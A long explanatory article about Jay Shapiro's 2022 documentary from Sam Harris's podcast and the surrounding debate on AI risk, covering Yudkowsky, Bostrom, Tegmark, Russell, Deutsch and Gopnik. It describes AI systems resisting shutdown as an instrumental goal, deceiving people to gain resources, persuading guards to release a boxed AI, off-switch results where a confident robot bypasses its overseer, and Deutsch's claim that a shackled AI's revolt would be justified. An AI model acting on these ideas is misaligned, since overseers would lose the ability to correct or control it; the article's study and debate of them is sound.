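# Sam Harris's "Making Sense of Artificial Intelligence" and the dispute over AI risk on his podcast

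## The 2022 documentary: who made it, who speaks and in what order

"Making Sense of Artificial Intelligence" is an audio documentary about AI and the danger it may pose to humanity. The filmmaker Jay Shapiro made it from old interviews on Making Sense, the American author Sam Harris's podcast, and added new narration between them. It came out on 22 November 2022 as the first of ten episodes in the series The Essential Sam Harris. The documentary draws on eight thinkers. Four fear that machines more capable than people will escape human control, and two doubt that this fear rests on a sound idea of intelligence. The other two discuss the related topics of weapons and life among humanlike machines.

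Harris studied philosophy at Stanford, took a doctorate in neuroscience at the University of California, Los Angeles, and became known for *The End of Faith*, a book against religion. He is not an AI researcher. On Making Sense, which he began in 2013 under the name Waking Up, he talks at length, usually with one guest, about consciousness, morality, religion, politics and, increasingly since 2016, AI. He regards advanced AI as an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent ruin of humanity's prospects, and he presses that view on guests who reject it. The documentary reuses his interviews, in which he sides with the guests who worry about AI and against those who doubt the risk.

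Shapiro's profile at the philosophy festival HowTheLightGetsIn credits him with directing an earlier film about Harris, *Islam and the Future of Tolerance*, which covers his dialogue with Maajid Nawaz, a former Islamist who became a campaigner against extremism. According to Summify's *Making Sense of Artificial Intelligence*, a machine-made summary, Shapiro says in his introduction to the documentary that many of the podcast's old episodes are still valuable but listeners have forgotten them. He wanted to revive them for newcomers and long-time fans, and to leave room for critical perspectives and his own interpretations. Megan Phelps-Roper, a writer who left the Westboro Baptist Church and has been Harris's guest several times, reads much of the narration.

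Harris chose the guests and interviewed them over several years, with no documentary in mind. Shapiro conceived the series, gathered the exchanges and framed them. Harris had already published a book of his favourite conversations in 2020. Publishers Weekly's review, *Making Sense*, singled out the one with the philosopher Nick Bostrom on existential risk, so Shapiro did not impose the theme on the archive.

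The official description in Making Sense (2022) dealt only briefly with the series' openness to criticism, promising "original analysis, critical perspective, and novel thought experiments" alongside the old exchanges. It addressed both beginners and listeners who think they have made up their minds. The wording was general, and Making Sense (2022) repeated it three weeks later for the second episode, on consciousness, adding that each episode closes with recommended films, books and music. The other eight episodes covered morality, violence, free will, belief, nuclear war, social media, death and meditation, the last of them in June 2023.

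### The running order and its concepts

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a decision theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, opens the documentary. His clips probably come from *AI*, a 2018 Making Sense conversation that covered the types of AI, the alignment problem and the possibility of a future system deceiving people. His segment introduces most of the terms the later speakers use.

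The documentary defines intelligence as the ability to reach goals in many different environments, with flexibility and learning, rather than as a single score. Narrow AI is a system that is good at one kind of task, such as playing chess or recognising images. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be a system able to learn and solve problems across roughly the range that humans can. Superintelligence would be a system far better than humans at nearly all mental work. Shapiro's examples of progress from narrow towards more general AI come from the company DeepMind. Its program AlphaGo could play only the board game Go. The later AlphaZero taught itself Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself, and beat the best specialised programs at each. AlphaZero was still narrow AI because it could only play such games, but it used the same method to learn all three.

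"Human-level AI" is an imprecise phrase on these definitions. Narrow systems already outperform people in their own fields, and a machine that acquired the full range of human abilities while keeping the speed and memory of existing software would be ahead of people in many respects from the start.

The control problem is how people could keep a system more capable than themselves from acting against their wishes. The documentary illustrates it with an image from the physicist Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0*, in which an adult is locked in a prison run by five-year-olds. The adult wants to help the children and could, but has to explain everything slowly through the bars to people who cannot follow, and so has a good reason to get out, not least for the children's sake. In this picture, the system needs no malice to escape. The comparison also makes escape look certain, because anyone can imagine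 outwitting a five-year-old, but the two sides dispute whether a machine would surpass adults as far as adults surpass small children.

Value alignment means making a system's goals match what people want, including what they fail to say. King Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold, and it did, including his food. The modern version is the paperclip maximizer, an imaginary superintelligence that is told to make paperclips and turns everything within reach into them. The documentary separates several difficulties that the Midas story combines. The machine has to work out what people mean, adopt that as its own goal, and keep the goal while it rewrites and improves itself. A system that understood what people meant would not necessarily adopt it as a goal, so it could know that nobody wanted the planet turned into paperclips and still do it. People also have little practice at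 writing down their wishes completely, as the long history of legal loopholes suggests.

Control and alignment can partly substitute for each other. People would hardly need to restrain a system whose goals reliably matched their own, and if they could reliably restrain a system, they could take their time correcting its goals. The worry is acute only if both fail. Shapiro shows that this worry is old. He cites a 1951 radio talk by the computing pioneer Alan Turing about machines that might outthink people, and a warning by Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, against building machines whose purposes people could not effectively interfere with. Wiener had noticed a 1959 program that learned to play checkers better than the man who wrote it.

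Next comes Bostrom's sorting of advanced systems into four types, from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*:

- An oracle answers questions.
- A genie carries out a command, then stops and waits for the next one.
- A sovereign has an open-ended mandate and acts in the world on its own judgement, in pursuit of some broad and perhaps very distant aim.
- A tool is meant to work like ordinary software, with no aims of its own.

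Bostrom's discussion shows that oracles, genies and tools can also be dangerous, although the list looks like a ranking by safety, with sovereigns the most dangerous. People act on an oracle's answers, so a bad answer can do harm. A genie that takes orders literally can produce results its user didn't want, as in the story of Midas, while one that grasps the intention behind them needs to understand human wishes nearly as well as a sovereign does. A tool powerful enough to search for its own solution to a problem may find one that nobody intended. Bostrom may be present in the documentary only through this scheme. Making Sense advertised an introduction to the four types "as physicist Max Tegmark outlines just how careful we need to be" but no conversation with Bostrom, though Harris had interviewed him in 2019.

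Tegmark's segment is about caution. People have learned from accidents with most technologies, and the documentary's alternative is safety engineering modelled on the Apollo programme, whose planners worked through what could go wrong before anyone flew. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, then discusses value alignment in more detail. He gives the worried side its professional standing, as co-author of what Making Sense's *Possible Minds* (2019) describes as the most widely used textbook on AI.

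The subject shifts with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who speaks about geopolitics and about AI in the hands of armies and terrorists. A weapon that does what a terrorist wants is aligned with its user and under the user's control. Solving the two problems from the first half, alignment and control, would therefore not reduce this danger, and might increase it by making the weapon more dependable. International rivalry also makes Tegmark's advice harder to follow, because a country that stops to do its safety engineering may fear that a rival will not. Schmidt's segment belongs to neither camp, because one can take his concern seriously without believing in superintelligence.

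The psychologist Paul Bloom turns the discussion to consciousness and to the ethics and psychology of living with humanlike machines. The most likely source is his 2016 conversation with Harris, "Abusing Dolores", whose title refers to an android in the television series *Westworld* that human visitors mistreat for amusement. If the android can suffer, cruelty wrongs it. If it feels nothing, there is still the question of how people are affected by practising cruelty on something that looks and pleads like a person. That question can be asked without a theory of consciousness, and it applies to any convincingly humanlike machine, even one without advanced intelligence.

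The doubters speak last in the programme. Alison Gopnik, a developmental psychologist at Berkeley, reconsiders the general concept of intelligence and asks whether deep learning, the training of large artificial neural networks on data, leads towards superintelligence. The final speaker, the Oxford physicist David Deutsch, argues that many fears about value alignment come from misunderstanding how knowledge grows.

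### What the order does for each side

The worried speakers get to define the terms, and the terms are not neutral. "The control problem" presupposes that something will need controlling. "AGI" and "superintelligence" place chess programs, people and future machines on a single scale, which Gopnik questions. She speaks after six segments, several of which rely on that scale, so a newcomer will tend to hear her as qualifying an established idea when she is disputing it. Shapiro could hardly have avoided this entirely, since an objection makes little sense before the claim it answers. But he could have put each doubt next to the relevant claim, and he chose to keep the doubts for the end.

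The doubters get the last word, and no later guest answers Deutsch. The official description also leans their way a little, since "our super-intelligent overlords", its phrase for what deep learning might be leading to, is too flippant for a danger listeners are meant to dread. Deutsch seems to be replying to the other guests only because of how the documentary is edited. In the episode list that accompanies Making Sense's *Knowledge Work* (2024), his two conversations with Harris are numbers 22 and 52. Russell first appears at 53, Tegmark's "Frontiers of Intelligence" is number 94, and Yudkowsky and Gopnik first appear at 116 and 153. Deutsch could hardly have been answering what Russell, Tegmark and Yudkowsky told Harris in those later episodes.

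That Deutsch speaks last doesn't necessarily mean Shapiro agrees with him. The consciousness episode follows a similar order. It begins with David Chalmers, who named the "hard problem" of consciousness, and ends with Donald Hoffman, who holds that the physical world people seem to move about in is a kind of interface that hides reality from them. Judging by only these two episodes, Shapiro seems to make a habit of ending with the speaker who most upsets the preceding discussion.

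The documentary's description doesn't name Jeff Hawkins or Kevin Kelly, two doubters Harris had already interviewed. Hawkins, an inventor and brain theorist, sees little danger in intelligent machines as such, and Kelly, a technology writer, published an essay in 2017 calling superhuman AI a myth. Podcast Mentions' *Making Sense of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which lists books mentioned in the documentary, does include a sceptical book, *Rebooting AI*, a critique of deep learning by Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis. It also lists *Superintelligence*, *Life 3.0* and Russell's *Human Compatible*, all three by authors who worry about AI risk.

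### The free version and the subscriber version

How much of this balance a listener hears may depend on whether they subscribe. The free version of the documentary runs for about 68 minutes, while the subscriber version is listed at 2 hours 12 minutes. Harris commonly gives non-subscribers the opening stretch of an episode. In the next numbered episode, a conversation with the computer scientist Cal Newport, only the first hour and nine minutes were free, according to Newport's *Making Sense with Sam Harris*.

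If the documentary stops in the same way, free listeners hear the first half. If its eight segments were equal, each would last sixteen and a half minutes, and the cut would fall just after the fourth, which is Russell's. The real segments are surely unequal, so this is only a rough guide. Summify's machine summary of the free version fits it fairly well, since it covers Bostrom's scheme, Tegmark and Russell and none of the four speakers who follow. But the summary also omits Yudkowsky, who comes first, so it is poor evidence about who else is absent. It is plausible but unconfirmed that free listeners never reach Gopnik and Deutsch. If they don't, the order of speakers matters far more than it does in the full version, because the free audience would hear the worried side's vocabulary and arguments while the two chief objectors stayed behind the paywall.

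### After the release

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, eight days after the documentary. ChatGPT runs on a large language model (LLM), a system trained to predict text. According to Harvard Gazette's *‘Harvard Thinking’: Is AI friend or foe?* (2024), its launch intensified the public dispute over whether AI would help or ruin humanity. Shapiro's main examples of progress had been programs that play board games. Such a program has an explicit goal, winning, which makes it natural to picture a more powerful machine that pursues its one goal too well. It is less obvious what goal an LLM has, if any, and people who heard the documentary a few weeks after its release were already thinking of ChatGPT instead of game-playing programs.

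No later official compilation appears to have updated the debate. Marcus first argued the matter with Harris in the Making Sense episode *The Trouble with AI* (2023), which paired him with Russell, and the investor Marc Andreessen debated AI with Harris that June. Both episodes came too late for Shapiro to include. Marcus, Andreessen and Hawkins appear in separate episodes, and there is no second AI documentary in Harris's episode list up to April 2024 or among the recent episodes on Sam Harris' *All Content* in 2026.

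The nearest thing is *The Last Invention*, a series by the journalists Gregory Warner and Andy Mills on the hype and fear around AI. Harris introduced its first episode on his podcast in October 2025 (Making Sense, 2025). The series sets out to present both sides, and according to Summify, Harris acknowledged in that episode that he leans heavily towards one of them.

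## The case for danger in Harris's conversations, 2016 to 2019

Harris had already taken a side by June 2016, when he gave a TED talk on AI. The talk contains his own argument in its most compact form. Harris, in *Can we build AI without losing control over it?*, told listeners who doubted that superintelligence was coming that they had to reject one of three assumptions:

1. Intelligence is a matter of information processing in physical systems. The brain consists of atoms and manages it, so other arrangements of atoms could too.
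2. People will go on improving their machines, because intelligence is so useful that only the collapse of civilisation would stop them.
3. Humans do not stand at the summit of intelligence, or probably anywhere near it.

Together these make a good case that superintelligence will arrive at some point. Harris added that the speed of progress is irrelevant because any progress will get there eventually. That is too strong, since a quantity can grow forever without passing a given level: the sum 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ... never exceeds 1. His argument works only if progress doesn't level off below human intelligence. Engineers may not find a way to reach that level, even though the brain shows that matter can.

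To argue that machines could far exceed human intelligence, Harris relied mainly on speed. Electronic circuits run about a million times faster than biochemical ones, so a machine no cleverer than a team of Stanford researchers would do some 20,000 years of their work in a week. The arithmetic is right, but it applies only to thinking. Thinking faster doesn't shorten a drug trial, so a very fast mind would spend most of the trial waiting. Mathematics and programming involve much less waiting.

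None of this shows that superintelligence would be dangerous, since a machine vastly more capable than people might do exactly what they want. To argue that it would be, Harris compared how it might treat people with how people treat ants. People don't hate ants, and some take care to step over them, but they destroy a colony without a qualm when it is in the way of a building. He feared that even the slightest divergence between a superintelligence's goals and human ones could end the same way. The comparison supports the claim that the weaker party loses if the goals conflict. But it gives no reason to think that they will conflict, and it is little guide to slight divergences because human and ant goals differ enormously. The argument also needs a premise about what goals such machines would have, which Harris's guests supplied.

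### Intelligence without good goals

Yudkowsky made the fullest case for danger in February 2018. In MIRI's transcript, *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on "AI: Racing Toward the Brink"* (2018), he defended the "orthogonality thesis", a name he thought came from Bostrom. The thesis is that a system of any level of intelligence can pursue almost any goal. "Orthogonal" means at right angles, like the axes of a graph, where a point can move along one axis without changing its position on the other.

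Yudkowsky begins his argument by imagining that a being from another dimension offers humanity a fortune for every paperclip people make. People would become extremely good at making paperclips. They would keep farming so that workers didn't starve, research better methods, and defend the factories against attack. People's final aim would be the reward, but Yudkowsky claims that a machine could do all the same planning with paperclips as its final aim. If the planning is intelligent when people do it, it is hard to see why it wouldn't be when a machine does.

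He connected this with David Hume's observation that premises about what is cannot by themselves establish what ought to be. How many paperclips a policy would produce is a factual question, and so is which policy would produce a great many. A system that keeps answering such questions and acts on the answers is already a paperclip maximizer, and it never has to judge whether paperclips are worth having. More knowledge would improve its answers without giving it a reason to consider other questions.

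Harris was an unlikely person to accept this, because he thinks the is–ought distinction is specious and that moral questions are at bottom factual questions about the experiences of conscious creatures. He accepted the conclusion anyway, because a machine might know every moral fact without being built to act on them. Someone who believes in objective moral truth can therefore still share the worry. Rejecting it would require the much stronger claim that knowing what is good moves any sufficiently intelligent mind to pursue it.

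But the thesis concerns which minds are possible, and nobody may ever build some of them. Yudkowsky himself said it does not describe people, whose values can change as they become smarter. He also rejected the popular version of the paperclip story, in which somebody foolishly orders a machine to make paperclips. In his original version, the builders intend a sensible goal but fail to install it, and the machine ends up with an arbitrary one that happens to be best satisfied by tiny molecular shapes like paperclips.

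Yudkowsky cited evolution as a reason to expect builders to fail like that. Natural selection favoured only the spread of genes, yet it produced humans, who have hundreds of goals and no built-in aim of spreading their genes as widely as possible. He expected something similar from gradient descent, the standard method of training neural networks, which adjusts a network in many small steps to improve its score. Training a system to produce a result need not give it that result as its goal. Evolution is a single precedent, and no engineers were inspecting and correcting its products along the way. But it is also the only known case of an optimising process that produced general intelligence, so it deserves some weight.

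### Why different goals lead to conflict

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* gives a reason to expect conflict even when a machine's final goal has nothing to do with people, which the comparison with ants did not. It argues that some goals are worth pursuing because they help with almost any other goal. Bostrom calls these instrumental goals, and lists staying in existence, keeping one's present goals, becoming more intelligent, improving one's technology and acquiring resources. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro had made a similar argument in 2008, and Yudkowsky made the point about survival to Harris by quoting Russell's line that a machine can't fetch the coffee if it is dead. Even a machine devoted to some obscure branch of geometry would have a use for more computers and electricity, and a reason to stop people from switching it off.

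The strength of the pressure depends on the goal, and fetching one cup of coffee seems to require very little power. Yudkowsky answered that even a small task leaves room for extreme measures if the machine tries to make success as nearly certain as it can. His example was putting two strawberries, identical cell by cell, on a plate. A powerful enough system might build fortresses around them to protect the plan. He thought that getting a machine to do this one job without wrecking the world would solve most of the alignment problem, even though the job involves no moral dilemma.

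The same argument applies to deception. A con man lies to get money, whether or not he enjoys lying. A machine that understood people well enough would know that they give more resources to a system they believe is friendly. Nobody would have to train it to deceive, because a general ability to predict people's behavior would be enough.

Harris also raised the obvious remedy of keeping the machine off the internet and unplugging it at the first sign of trouble. Yudkowsky replied by describing an experiment he had run with two members of an internet mailing list, each of whom had insisted that nothing could persuade them to release a boxed AI. He played the AI in a text chat and promised one of them $10 and the other $20 if they held out. Both let him out. The participants agreed to keep what he had typed secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether his method would work on a trained guard with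 more at stake. Two volunteers are thin evidence about containment in general, but they do show that a person's certainty that they could resist is a poor guide to whether they will.

Tegmark appeared on the podcast in August 2017, around the publication of his book *Life 3.0*. The book locates the danger of AI in competence rather than malice, as Harris had in his TED talk. A listener's *Notes* (2017) on the episode include the example of a passenger who asks to get to the airport as fast as possible. The passenger assumes many conditions, such as arriving alive, and a computer may miss them all. Tegmark argues for planning ahead instead of learning from accidents, an argument the documentary also uses. It depends on the first serious mistake with AI being irreversible. Instrumental goals are one reason it might be, because a machine with a faulty goal would have an incentive to stop people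 from repairing it.

### A danger that good alignment would leave in place

Bostrom and Harris spoke in March 2019, only partly about AI. Harris (2019) listed the topics of the episode, *Will We Destroy the Future?*, as including nuclear deterrence, "the vulnerable world hypothesis" and the possible need for "turnkey totalitarianism". Bostrom pictures invention as drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, and some grey. The hypothesis is that the urn contains a black ball, a technology that almost certainly devastates any civilisation that discovers it while organised roughly as ours is. In such a civilisation, states cannot reliably stop individuals, no authority can reliably stop states, and at least a few people would use the technology destructively. Nuclear weapons need rare materials and large factories, but if physics had allowed anyone to make one in a kitchen,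 cities might not have survived the discovery.

Under the hypothesis, even an obedient AI short of superintelligence could be a black ball if it helped anyone design a plague. Harris had made a related point in 2016. He said that even a rumour that a company was about to deploy a perfectly safe superintelligence might provoke a rival power, since a six-month lead would amount to 500,000 years of work.

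The disturbing remedy is turnkey totalitarianism, a system of surveillance and control kept ready in case it becomes necessary. It might stop a lone destroyer, but whoever controlled it could use it for other reasons, and a tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow would itself count as an existential catastrophe. The case for building such a system depends on how likely a black ball is, and the urn metaphor provides no way to estimate that.

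### Russell's proposal and the off switch

Russell, who first appeared on the podcast in 2016, accepts the argument about instrumental goals and objects to the way engineers set goals. They usually give a machine a fixed objective to pursue as well as it can. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) sets out his alternative. The machine should aim to satisfy human preferences, start out uncertain what they are, and treat human behaviour as the ultimate source of evidence about them.

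In the same year, *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-authored, showed mathematically why the uncertainty matters. A robot considering an action can take it immediately without human oversight, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for a human to decide whether to allow it. The robot aims to do what is good for the human, but it does not know how good the action is.

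Suppose, for example, that the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Acting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot waits, a human who knows the true value allows the good action and blocks the bad one, so waiting is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8. The robot therefore does better by leaving the switch alone. It doesn't need a rule telling it to obey, because the human's decision reflects information the robot lacks.

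Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that, in general, if the human always chooses correctly, waiting is never worse than the alternatives and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. The advantage shrinks as the robot becomes more certain, and shrinks further if the human makes mistakes. In the example, a human who chooses wrongly one time in ten, whether the action is good or bad, lowers the value of waiting from 8 to 6.8. The table keeps the payoffs of +10 and −20 and varies the robot's confidence that the action is good.

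| Probability that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting, if the human never errs | Advantage of waiting | Human error rate that cancels the advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 8 | 4 | 33% |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 2 | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 0.2 | 2% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0% |

A robot that is 99 per cent sure should therefore bypass anyone who errs more than about one time in fifty. This is sometimes right. The paper's example is a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not give its passenger an off switch. But a robot that is confident but mistaken about what people want would treat adults the same way.

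For a robot whose beliefs about the action's value follow a bell curve, the paper gives the advantage of waiting as

Δ = σ² · E[π′] − |μ| · Pr(C)

Here μ is the average value the robot expects and σ² is the variance, a measure of its uncertainty. π′ is the rate at which the human becomes more likely to allow an action as its value rises, and E[π′] is the average of that rate. Pr(C) is the probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is the gain from a sensible human's information, and the second is what the robot would lose if the overruling were random. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) later dropped the bell curve and the original model of human error as unrealistic. It allowed for any beliefs the robot might have and any pattern of human mistakes, and found that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

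Designers cannot solve the problem by making the robot as unsure as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that excess uncertainty makes the robot less useful, and that this loss grows with the number of actions it has to choose among. They also pointed out that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information in their game. If it had other sources, it might disable the switch, get the information from them and then decide for itself. Yudkowsky has raised the related objection that a machine that has learned everything it can from people has no further reason to defer to them, even if it learned the wrong lesson. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, an earlier attempt from his own institute, a 2015 paper that he co-wrote, could at best make a robot indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off.

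The model also lets the human know everything relevant that the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, again with Russell among the authors, removed that assumption. In their example a person wants to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs the old or the new version of its operating system, and the assistant knows only which version its code suits. The four combinations are equally likely:

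- Old code on the old system is worth +3.
- Old code on the new system fails harmlessly, at −1.
- New code on the old system crashes the computer, at −5.
- New code on the new system is worth +5.

If the assistant always asks, her best policy is to refuse on the old system and agree on the new one, for an average payoff of 1. If it runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average rises to 7/4. So an assistant that fully shares her aims does best by sometimes bypassing her, even though she is perfectly rational. Garber and colleagues also found cases in which giving the human more information made the assistant defer less. This matters for superintelligence, which would presumably know much that its overseers did not.

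*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) proposes giving a shutdown command strict priority, so that no amount of success at other tasks could outweigh it, while keeping Russell's uncertainty for everything else. This deals with the overconfident robot in theory, but engineers would still have to build that priority into a real system, which Yudkowsky sees as the difficult part.

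### Whether there is time

Yudkowsky, Bostrom, Tegmark and Russell all think the danger is real and work on it should not wait. They disagree about how close anyone is to a solution. Russell has a research programme with theorems, and his papers present machines that are uncertain about their objectives as a promising way to make AI both safe and useful. Tegmark treats safety as engineering to be done alongside AI research. The listener's *Notes* begin with what superintelligence could do for medicine and justice, and also mention making computers unhackable, containing systems during development and getting them to explain their decisions.

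Yudkowsky was far gloomier, though he didn't think alignment impossible. He said a textbook from sixty years in the future might contain a fairly simple solution. He feared that a safe system would take two years longer to build than a careless one, and that the careless one would arrive first and leave no time to finish the safe one. The two years were an illustration, not an estimate from data. His fear also depends on capability rising rapidly, over a year or less. His main example was AlphaZero, which mastered Go within a day. But Go has fixed rules and allows unlimited practice against oneself, and the economist Robin Hanson had objected that progress would look different once systems became general. Yudkowsky returned to the podcast in 2025 with the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

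Harris agreed with Yudkowsky that the problem was urgent but didn't adopt his timetable. In the TED talk he called the reply that superintelligence is fifty years away a non sequitur, since nobody knows how long it will take to make superintelligence safe. He is right that a distant date is not reassuring on its own, but not knowing how long safety will take also doesn't prove that it will take too long. Harris admitted that he had no solution, and called for something like a Manhattan Project to prevent an arms race and work out how to align the machines.

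Yudkowsky and Bostrom seem furthest apart on misuse. When Harris said that most people see the real problem as bad actors with a powerful but safe AI, Yudkowsky replied that they were "just wrong" about where the problem lies, because nobody yet knew how to build the safe AI. But Bostrom's vulnerable world is dangerous because of such actors. Yudkowsky's plan for success also ended in worldwide control. He told Harris that the first aligned AGI should be given the narrow task of installing off switches in the world's graphics processors, the chips that train AI, and shutting them down if anyone seemed to be building a dangerous rival.

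## Deutsch, Gopnik and Hawkins: doubts about what intelligence is

In the argument that AI is dangerous, intelligence is a single capacity that could rise far above the human level and serve almost any goal. Deutsch denies that there is a higher kind of understanding for machines to reach, and Gopnik doubts that intelligence is one capacity. Hawkins agrees with Yudkowsky that intelligence and goals are separate, but thinks this is a reason to worry less.

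### Deutsch: a thinking machine would be a person

Deutsch first appeared on the podcast in December 2015, in Making Sense's *Surviving the Cosmos* (2015), when Harris had only recently become interested in AI. Harris worried that a superintelligent alien might have no more success explaining the universe to people than Deutsch would have teaching quantum computation to a chicken. In the transcript, Waking Up's *Surviving the Cosmos* (2016), Deutsch's answer has roughly four steps:

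1. There is only one kind of information processing, the kind Turing described, and any universal computer can do all of it, given enough memory and time.
2. The human brain is such a computer, and it can create knowledge. People guess at explanations and criticise the guesses, and keep whatever survives until something better comes along.
3. A machine that did the same could differ from people only in its speed, its memory and what it happened to know.
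4. People can extend their own speed and memory. They began with writing, now use computers, and may one day use brain implants.

Deutsch concludes that such a machine would be a person. It would grow up in human culture, as a child does, and be dangerous in the way people are. That danger is serious, since he also said that people might need to misuse knowledge only once to end the whole human project. But he called the idea that AIs are more dangerous than humans "racist", and compared the fear of them to the fear of wayward teenagers.

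Harris replied with a thought experiment in which a plague in 1850 killed everyone with an IQ above 100, and no one born afterwards exceeded that score. He thought that nobody would have invented the computer and that a whole domain of facts would have remained inaccessible to humanity. Deutsch answered that something like this had happened. For most of their existence, he said, people had the capacity for science but made almost no progress because their culture was wrong. He also guessed that a chimpanzee's brain could hold the knowledge that makes someone a person, if surgeons could somehow put it there.

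Universality doesn't settle this, because it concerns what a computer can work out eventually. A machine might beat people at everything even if they could, in principle, follow all its thoughts. A person with pencil and paper could carry out every step of a chess program, but if the program examines ten million positions a second and the person manages one a minute, the person needs 19 years to match one second of its play.

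Deutsch also objects to fixing a machine's values in advance. People start with inborn desires and revise them by the same guessing and criticism that improve scientific theories. His favourite example is parachuting, where people turn an inborn fear of heights into fun. A machine that creates knowledge would revise its values too, starting from ours, since its makers have no other culture to give it. Values it couldn't change would preserve its makers' mistakes. Deutsch thinks that "shackling" such a machine would make a slave revolt very likely, and that the revolt would be justified.

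Deutsch's second conversation with Harris developed the same view of knowledge. In *Finding Our Way*, Harris recalls that Deutsch had read *The Moral Landscape*, Harris's book on moral truth, and wanted to discuss it privately, but Harris persuaded him to record the discussion. In *On the theory on mind pleasure vs joy*, a partial transcript, Harris imagined a machine that could give people any conscious experience they chose. Deutsch objected that people will always have limited knowledge, so the machine could offer only the states they already knew about. Limited knowledge would also hinder anyone trying to write down humanity's final values.

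This is a good argument against a permanent list of values, but a weaker one against the paperclip maximizer, which on Yudkowsky's account could keep learning without changing its aim. Deutsch says that knowledge can't have an unchangeable foundation of this kind, but the parachutist example doesn't prove it, since a desire for excitement may have outweighed the fear. The objection mostly doesn't apply to Russell's proposal, because his machine has no fixed list and keeps learning what people want. But it would still serve human preferences instead of its own, which Deutsch would presumably call slavery if the machine were a person.

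Harris asked whether any deep principle prevents people from building the nightmare machine. Deutsch said no. He thought society's ways of correcting errors should stop anyone from building a paperclip maximizer, but they are imperfect and have failed before. Harris pointed out that this was a much weaker claim than the one about universality, and Deutsch agreed. It concerned what people can achieve "if we play our cards right", not what must be so. Deutsch found it plausible that civilisation would make itself stable, with or without AI, and plausible that it wouldn't. So he is confident that people could understand a superintelligence but not that they would survive one, and he and Harris differ mainly about the odds of survival.

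### Whether speed is dangerous by itself

Harris's strongest reply was about speed. Using figures that he would use again in his TED talk six months later, he said that every week would give the artificial teenagers 20,000 years to scheme. Deutsch answered that they would have to do one year of thinking before they did 20,000, and at that point they would want to take people along with them. If they were only five years ahead, he said, people could adopt their better ideas and argue them out of the worse ones.

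How long people would have for that discussion depends on the speed-up.

| Machine's speed compared with a person's | Thinking it does in one week | Time it needs for five years' thinking |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 10 weeks | 6 months |
| 1,000 times | 19 years | 44 hours |
| 1,000,000 times | 19,000 years | under 3 minutes |

Nobody can hold a useful debate about values in three minutes. But Deutsch added that slower versions would come first, and that people could use the same technology to speed up their own brains. Harris asked what would happen if the machine turned out to be easier to build than a brain implant. This is a serious difficulty, because a program can move to a faster chip as soon as one is available, while an implant requires surgery and an understanding of the brain. Deutsch thought the scenario implausible. Even if it happened, he said, the machine's values would be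 no stranger than those our descendants would have in 20,000 years without AI. Harris replied that this change would happen to people now alive, and that the machine might want their atoms for something else.

Speed doesn't give a machine a reason to harm anyone, but a large gap in speed is dangerous because the machine could act on a mistake before anyone had time to point it out. Deutsch expects creative minds to keep revising their values, so a machine that thought for 20,000 years would probably end up with very different ones. He expects the changes to be improvements on the whole, though he admits that no magical force guarantees it. He relies on criticism and correction as the safeguard, but courts, elections and scientific journals take months or years to correct anything.

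Deutsch still holds his view of speed. In Sana's *David Deutsch*, a podcast interview from September 2025, he granted that faster thinking would speed up pure mathematics, though not experiments that involve waiting. But he said a fast AGI would just be an AGI with a fast computer, and humans can have fast computers too. A person using a fast computer doesn't think faster, though, and still has to read and judge what it produces. Deutsch also doubted the value of a billion copies of one brilliant mind, because they would all compete for the same dream job. That may be true of a labour market, but a billion copies with one goal could divide a large task among themselves.

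### Gopnik: several kinds of intelligence

Gopnik spoke to Harris in April 2019, in an episode about *Possible Minds*, a book of essays on AI edited by John Brockman. The historian George Dyson and Russell were also guests, so listeners to the original episode heard both her doubts and Russell's worries.

Gopnik argues that intelligence consists of several abilities, some of which trade off against each other. One trade-off is between exploring, which means trying unlikely ideas to see what happens, and exploiting, which means using what one already knows to get results. A person has to explore to find anything new, but gets little done by exploring all the time. Children are built for exploring and adults more for exploiting. In *Alison Gopnik on Children, AI, and Modes of Thinking*, a March 2025 episode of Mindscape, she mocked the common assumption that intelligence grows through childhood,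 peaks in the 35-year-old psychologist or philosopher, and declines in old age.

An experiment that Gopnik and colleagues published in 2014 illustrates the trade-off. Young children and adults watched demonstrations in which a machine lit up only when two special objects were placed on it together. Then a new object failed to light the machine alone but lit it when a second object was added. If one special object is enough, only the second object can be special, but if it takes two, both must be. The children tended to apply the rule they had just seen and chose both, while the adults tended to fall back on the more familiar idea that one cause is enough. Experience usually makes adults quicker, but here it made them worse at learning something unusual.

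If intelligence is a set of separate abilities, "far more intelligent than humans" is as vague as "far more athletic than humans", since the best sprinter isn't the best weightlifter. Gopnik also doubts that deep learning leads to a general mind. A child experiments on the world and learns from a few examples, while a neural network typically needs enormous amounts of data, much of it made by people.

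That is a doubt about how superintelligence will be built, and Harris's TED argument doesn't depend on the method. He assumed only that people will keep improving their machines somehow. If deep learning is a dead end, engineers may have to copy the way children learn, and superintelligence may come later, but that wouldn't show whether it would be safe. A better understanding of how children learn might even make it arrive sooner.

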